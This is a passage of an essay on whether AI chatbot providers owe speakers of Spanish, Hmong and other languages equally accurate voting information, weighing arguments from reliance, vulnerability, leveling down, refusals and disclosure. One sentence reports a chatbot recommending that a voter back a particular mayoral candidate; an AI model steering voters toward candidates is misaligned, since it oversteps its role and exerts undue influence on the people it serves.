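Mor (2025), in *It's a Global Village (If You Speak the Right Language)*, defends something close to the view that chatbots should be equally accurate in every language that citizens speak. Mor starts from the philosopher Nancy Fraser's idea that justice requires "parity of participation", meaning social arrangements that let everyone take part as peers. Mor argues that language models prevent speakers of most languages from taking part in this way. Mor also cites Article 25 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which gives citizens the right to take part in public affairs without distinctions based on language.

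The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the first premise describes a duty of the state, and an equal chance overall doesn't require every source to be equally good. A Spanish speaker with an excellent county hotline and a mediocre chatbot may have as good a chance as an English speaker with a mediocre hotline and an excellent chatbot.

The covenant binds states, not companies, so for companies Mor relies on the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are not legally binding. Under these principles, a company should look for harm that its products contribute to, act on what it finds and check whether the action worked. Mor concludes that companies have a more moderate duty than states, and that dominant companies such as Google should meet a higher standard than small ones. This duty requires reasonable steps but not equal accuracy. It is strongest where the alternatives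 are poor, as they are for a Somali speaker in a county that offers nothing in Somali.

### Companies that invite people to rely on them

According to the argument from reliance, anyone who invites people to rely on her answers owes it to them to take reasonable care that the answers are good. A passerby who doesn't know where the polling place is can just say so, but if she puts up a booth marked "Voting information", she has to take more care. AI providers also invite people to rely on their answers, as OpenAI did when it announced voting information in ChatGPT "across languages". By this argument, they owe reasonable care in every language the invitation covers.

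Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) argue in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* that providers should have a related legal duty to reduce what they call careless speech, meaning confident answers with subtle mistakes, oversimplifications or misleading references. They find that current European duties to tell the truth rarely apply to private firms, so this would need new law. An answer that leaves out the witness is a good example of careless speech, because nothing in it looks wrong.

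Providers can reply that they warn users about errors. But Wachter and her co-authors say users are "only meekly warned", in notices that are easy to miss, while everything else about the product encourages trust. In 2024, for instance, Google offered Gemini as help with writing, planning and learning, and told users to double-check its responses.

Even if the warnings are too weak, the argument from reliance supports only a minimum standard of accuracy or an honest label, not equal accuracy. A provider that invites Spanish speakers to trust its answers owes them trustworthy answers, but it breaks no promise to them if its English score then rises from 90% to 98%. A provider could also reduce what it owes by promising less.

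A related argument is that chatbots have taken on a public function. The common law long required innkeepers and carriers to serve all comers because travelers depended on them. If voters now depend on chatbots in the same way, AI companies should serve them all equally well. States United expected millions of Americans to ask AI platforms how to take part in the 2026 midterms. Some voters ask about more than procedures. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Democrat who asked Claude about the Los Angeles mayoral primary and got a recommendation to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass.

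The argument depends on people using chatbots instead of official sources, and neither example shows that they do. Newspapers and party volunteers also explain voting rules, and hardly anyone thinks they must do so in every language. The comparison with innkeepers will become more convincing if election offices cut their services and leave voters with nowhere else to ask.

### Users who can't check the answer

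The philosopher Robert Goodin has argued that people have special responsibilities toward those who are vulnerable to their actions. Someone with limited English proficiency is more vulnerable to a chatbot's mistakes because she can't easily compare the answer with an English source. If Goodin is right, the provider owes her at least as much accuracy as it owes an English speaker. According to ISD, Max Read, who co-wrote the September 2026 study of chatbots and voting, cautioned non-English speakers in comments to POLITICO about getting information from AI.

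This argument could justify more than equality. Suppose a model gives complete answers 90% of the time in English and 80% in Spanish. English speakers discover half of the deficient answers by checking, and Spanish speakers discover one in ten. The shares of people who act on a deficient answer are then

English: 10% × 0.5 = 5%

Spanish: 20% × 0.9 = 18%

The gap between English and Spanish is larger for harm (13 points) than for accuracy (10 points). To bring the Spanish harm figure down to 5%, the model would have to give complete answers in Spanish about 94% of the time, which is more often than it does in English.

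The calculation depends on how often people check the answers they get, and nobody seems to have measured that in either language. If English speakers hardly ever check, being able to do so gives them little advantage. Many people who write in Spanish are bilingual and can check without difficulty. A provider could also make checking easier, for example by linking to the official page in Spanish. That would probably cost less than raising accuracy by 14 points.

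### Whose responsibility it is

One objection to a duty is that AI companies did not cause the problem that Section 203 of the Voting Rights Act addresses, and so don't share the government's obligation. Congress required governments to provide language help because their unequal schools and English-only ballots had kept people from voting, and AI companies were responsible for neither.

Kymlicka makes a related distinction between groups that a state absorbed, often by force, and immigrants who chose to come and so gave up some claims to public use of their language. Patten accepts a cautious version of it. Under this distinction, Navajo speakers would have a stronger claim than most immigrants. The Hmong fit neither group well, since many came as refugees after fighting on the American side in Laos.

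The objection fails if it assumes that only those who cause a problem have to help solve it. American law requires bus companies to accommodate wheelchairs, even though they didn't cause anyone's disability. The history explains why governments owe a particular kind of duty, but companies may owe one for another reason.

Some researchers also think AI developers are creating a new exclusion of their own. *Diversity and language technology* (2024) argues that the design of language technology itself favors certain languages. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026) reports that Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, has as many language models as Igbo, with about 31 million, so a shortage of speakers can't explain all of the neglect. But the paper links the strong position of European minority languages to public support from the European Union, so the difference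 is again partly due to governments. The number of models is also a poor measure of how well ChatGPT answers in Igbo.

A simpler objection is that accuracy about voting is the state's job. The state makes the rules, is the first to know when they change, and already has a duty to explain them. On this view, responsibility should stay with election offices because they are best placed to get the facts right.

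This is a good argument about the facts themselves, but official help is uneven. The Haas Jr. Fund, a California foundation, notes that a voter's experience can depend on her language, her county and how many of her neighbors speak the same language. If the official page mentions the witness but the chatbot's answer doesn't, no election office can fix that answer. It seems fair to hold officials responsible for the page and the provider responsible for how its chatbot uses it.

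A duty on companies could still give governments an excuse to do less. In a 2025 memo, the Justice Department already encouraged agencies to save money with machine translation. A legislature that put a duty on AI providers would therefore need to keep governments' own duties in place.

### Whether a worse answer is better than none

Before chatbots, a Hmong speaker in a small town might have had nobody to ask. If a chatbot now gives her a complete answer 40% of the time, the company seems to have done her a favor. This argument assumes that a service wrongs nobody if it leaves its users no worse off than they would be without it, and that a weak chatbot meets this condition. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer discussed the first assumption as the "nonworseness claim", the idea that helping someone on poor terms can't be worse than not helping at all.

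The second premise is often false, because a voter who trusts a wrong deadline may be worse off than if she had called the county.

The first premise is also doubtful, as an example from another philosopher, Joe Horton, suggests. A building is about to collapse on two children, and you can save one or both, but only by letting it crush your arms. It would be permissible to save neither, but if you accept the injury, it would be wrong to save only one, since saving both would hurt you no more. In the same way, a company may be free to offer no help with voting, but not to give Spanish speakers worse help than English speakers when removing the difference would cost it almost nothing.

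Horton's reasoning fits Spanish better than Hmong. A provider can check its Spanish answers against the same requirements for little extra money, while good answers in Hmong require graders and texts that are hard to find. Even for languages like Hmong, Mor warns against expecting speakers to be satisfied with any digital improvement, however small.

### Leveling down

A provider can satisfy a rule of equality by making its English answers worse. Critics argue that if equality were valuable in itself, this change would be an improvement in at least one way. Because it helps nobody, they conclude that it isn't an improvement in any way, and so equality isn't valuable in itself.

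Parfit (1991), in *Equality or priority*, made this objection to the view that inequality is bad in itself famous. Parfit distinguishes people who hold that view from people who object to inequality only when it is unjust, who can condemn the way a gap arose without welcoming every way of closing it. Parfit also describes an alternative, the priority view, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. On this view, improving the Hmong answers is urgent because Hmong speakers get so little from the chatbot, and the English score is irrelevant.

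Larry Temkin replies in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that the objection is much less damaging than many people think. The objection depends on the premise that nothing can be bad unless it is bad for someone. Temkin rejects this premise, arguing that it would be bad for the wicked to flourish more than the good even if nobody was worse off as a result. An egalitarian can therefore say that leveling down makes things better in one respect and much worse overall. This may well successfully defend equality as a value, but a legislature has to care about the overall result.

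Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell apply the objection to AI in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023). They criticize common fairness methods that close a gap between groups by making the system perform worse for everyone or for the better-served group. They cite as an example *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), in which the Supreme Court let Jackson, Mississippi, close its public swimming pools instead of desegregating them. The closure made Black and white residents formally equal but insulted Black residents. The researchers prefer minimum standards that a system must meet for every group, which for a chatbot would mean an accuracy floor.

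Voting complicates the objection because the weight of a vote depends on how many other people vote. Suppose 900 English speakers and 100 Spanish speakers rely on a chatbot, and only those who get a complete answer manage to vote. If the chatbot gives complete answers to 90% of the English speakers and 80% of the Spanish speakers, 810 English speakers and 80 Spanish speakers vote, so the Spanish speakers cast 9% of the votes. If the provider lowers the English rate to 80%, 720 English speakers vote, and the Spanish speakers' share of the votes rises to 10%, the same as their share of the users.

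So leveling down would give Spanish speakers as a group a fair share of influence. It would still be a terrible way to do it, because 90 people would lose their votes and no additional Spanish speaker would gain one. Public services don't work this way, because a tenant gains nothing when somebody else misses a deadline for a housing voucher.

### Refusals and dropped languages

If a law punishes a company for weak answers but not for refusing to answer, the company has a reason to refuse. People who would have received a useful answer then get none. Something similar happened in Canada in 2023, when Parliament passed a law to make large platforms pay news publishers. Meta responded by removing news from Facebook and Instagram there.

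Voting questions probably bring AI providers little money and a lot of trouble, so providers could easily stop answering them. Google had already replaced its written election summaries with links, even though no law on language accuracy applied to it.

A legislature could count a refusal as a failed answer and have a public body choose which languages to test, so that a provider couldn't improve its record by dropping Hmong. But a company could still stop answering voting questions in every language, and an American law that forced it to answer would face serious free-speech objections. The threat of withdrawal is a strong argument against heavy penalties for small gaps in accuracy, but a much weaker one against publishing scores, since a provider with an embarrassing score can keep answering while it improves.

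### A common language

The last objection is that citizens need a common language to debate with each other and to get ahead, and good services in other languages weaken their reason to learn it. On this view, the law should encourage English instead of requiring better service in Spanish.

Patten finds the first premise plausible and thinks that concern for equal opportunity often favors a common national language. In *E Pluribus Unum*, Rodríguez names the political scientist Samuel Huntington as the leading academic defender of a stronger view, that Mexican Americans will share in American society only if they "dream in English".

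She disputes the second premise, arguing that immigrants already want to learn English and fill the waiting lists for classes. But learning takes time, and in the meantime they can take part in public life only in a language they understand. She cites a 2004 survey in which just 6% of likely Hispanic voters got all their news in Spanish. She also argues that services in other languages help people trust public institutions and take part, though she accepts that budgets are limited and that a language group may have to reach a certain size before it receives these services.

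Learning English doesn't always end exclusion, either. Rodríguez recounts in *Accommodating Linguistic Difference* that in *Hernandez v. New York* (1991), the Supreme Court let prosecutors remove English-speaking potential jurors because they also spoke Spanish.

Van Parijs (2007), in *Tackling the Anglophone's Free Ride*, accepts English as the world's common language but points out that its native speakers benefit from other people's effort to learn it. He argues that people should share the cost of that effort in proportion to what they gain. His book *Linguistic justice for Europe and for the world* adds that native speakers get better opportunities, and that giving one language a privileged place fails to show equal respect for the others.

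Van Parijs puts more hope in compensation through "poaching" from the web than through a tax on English speakers. People who have learned English can freely use the material that English speakers put online. A chatbot that turns an English page into a Spanish answer makes this material available to people who haven't learned English, and an incomplete answer gives them less of it. But English speakers in general owe this compensation, so it isn't clear why OpenAI should provide it.

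Even if the objection is right about English, it has little bearing on accuracy. It might justify funding English classes, or even offering no Spanish at all, but it can't justify a Spanish answer that omits the witness, because the omission doesn't help anyone learn English.

### Five possible duties and one model

Suppose a model's answers to voting questions are complete 90% of the time in English, 80% in Spanish and 40% in Hmong. Five possible legal positions would lead to very different judgments of this model.

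| Duty | Spanish, 80% | Hmong, 40% | Easiest way to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict equality, within 5 points | Fails | Fails | Make English worse, or stop answering |
| Accuracy floor of 80% | Passes | Fails | Stop answering in Hmong |
| Reasonable steps | Depends on the provider's efforts | Depends on the provider's efforts | Document some testing and repairs |
| Disclosure by language | Passes once the score is public | Passes once the score is public | Publish the scores |
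| None | No test | No test | Do nothing |

Strict equality is the only standard under which the 10-point Spanish gap is necessarily a violation. The best argument for it is that some users can't check the answers they get, but a pass-or-fail version would do little for Hmong speakers. If the provider raised its Hmong score from 40% to 70%, it would still be in breach, so it would have little legal reason to begin improving. Penalties that shrink as the gap narrows would reward that progress, but they would also reward a provider for lowering its English score.

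The floor fits the argument from reliance, because users would know what they can count on. It also focuses effort on the language with the worst answers, in line with the priority view. But the provider would have no reason to improve its Spanish further, and doubling the Hmong score might take years. If the provider withdrew Hmong instead, out of every 100 people who asked in Hmong, 40 would lose a complete answer and 60 would be spared a deficient one.

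Reasonable steps would let the provider weigh costs, and a choice between languages shows how much this leaves open. Say that it gets 10,000 voting questions in Spanish and 500 in Hmong. The same money could raise Spanish from 80% to 85% or Hmong from 40% to 60%:

Spanish: 10,000 × 0.05 = 500 more complete answers

Hmong: 500 × 0.20 = 100 more complete answers

A provider that wants to give as many complete answers as possible will choose Spanish. One that follows the priority view will choose Hmong only if it values each extra Hmong answer more than five extra Spanish ones. Both choices sound reasonable, so unless a regulator says which it expects, the provider could defend almost anything it did.

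Disclosure burdens the provider least and avoids most of the objections. It doesn't reward leveling down or punish a company for answering in a difficult language, and election offices keep their own duties. It would help Spanish speakers most, since they can switch to a chatbot with a better score. A Hmong speaker may find that every chatbot is bad in Hmong, and she will learn this only if the warning appears in Hmong when she asks her question. The score could still help her indirectly if community groups use it to press the company.

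Without a duty, improvement depends on whether a provider wants to make it. Spanish speakers are a large market, so competition might eventually close the accuracy gap for them. But a company has almost no commercial reason to act on five hundred questions in Hmong. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* argues more generally that commercial AI developers build mainly for rich markets and dominant languages. Leaving the matter to the market therefore makes most sense for Spanish, where a duty would also be easier to meet.
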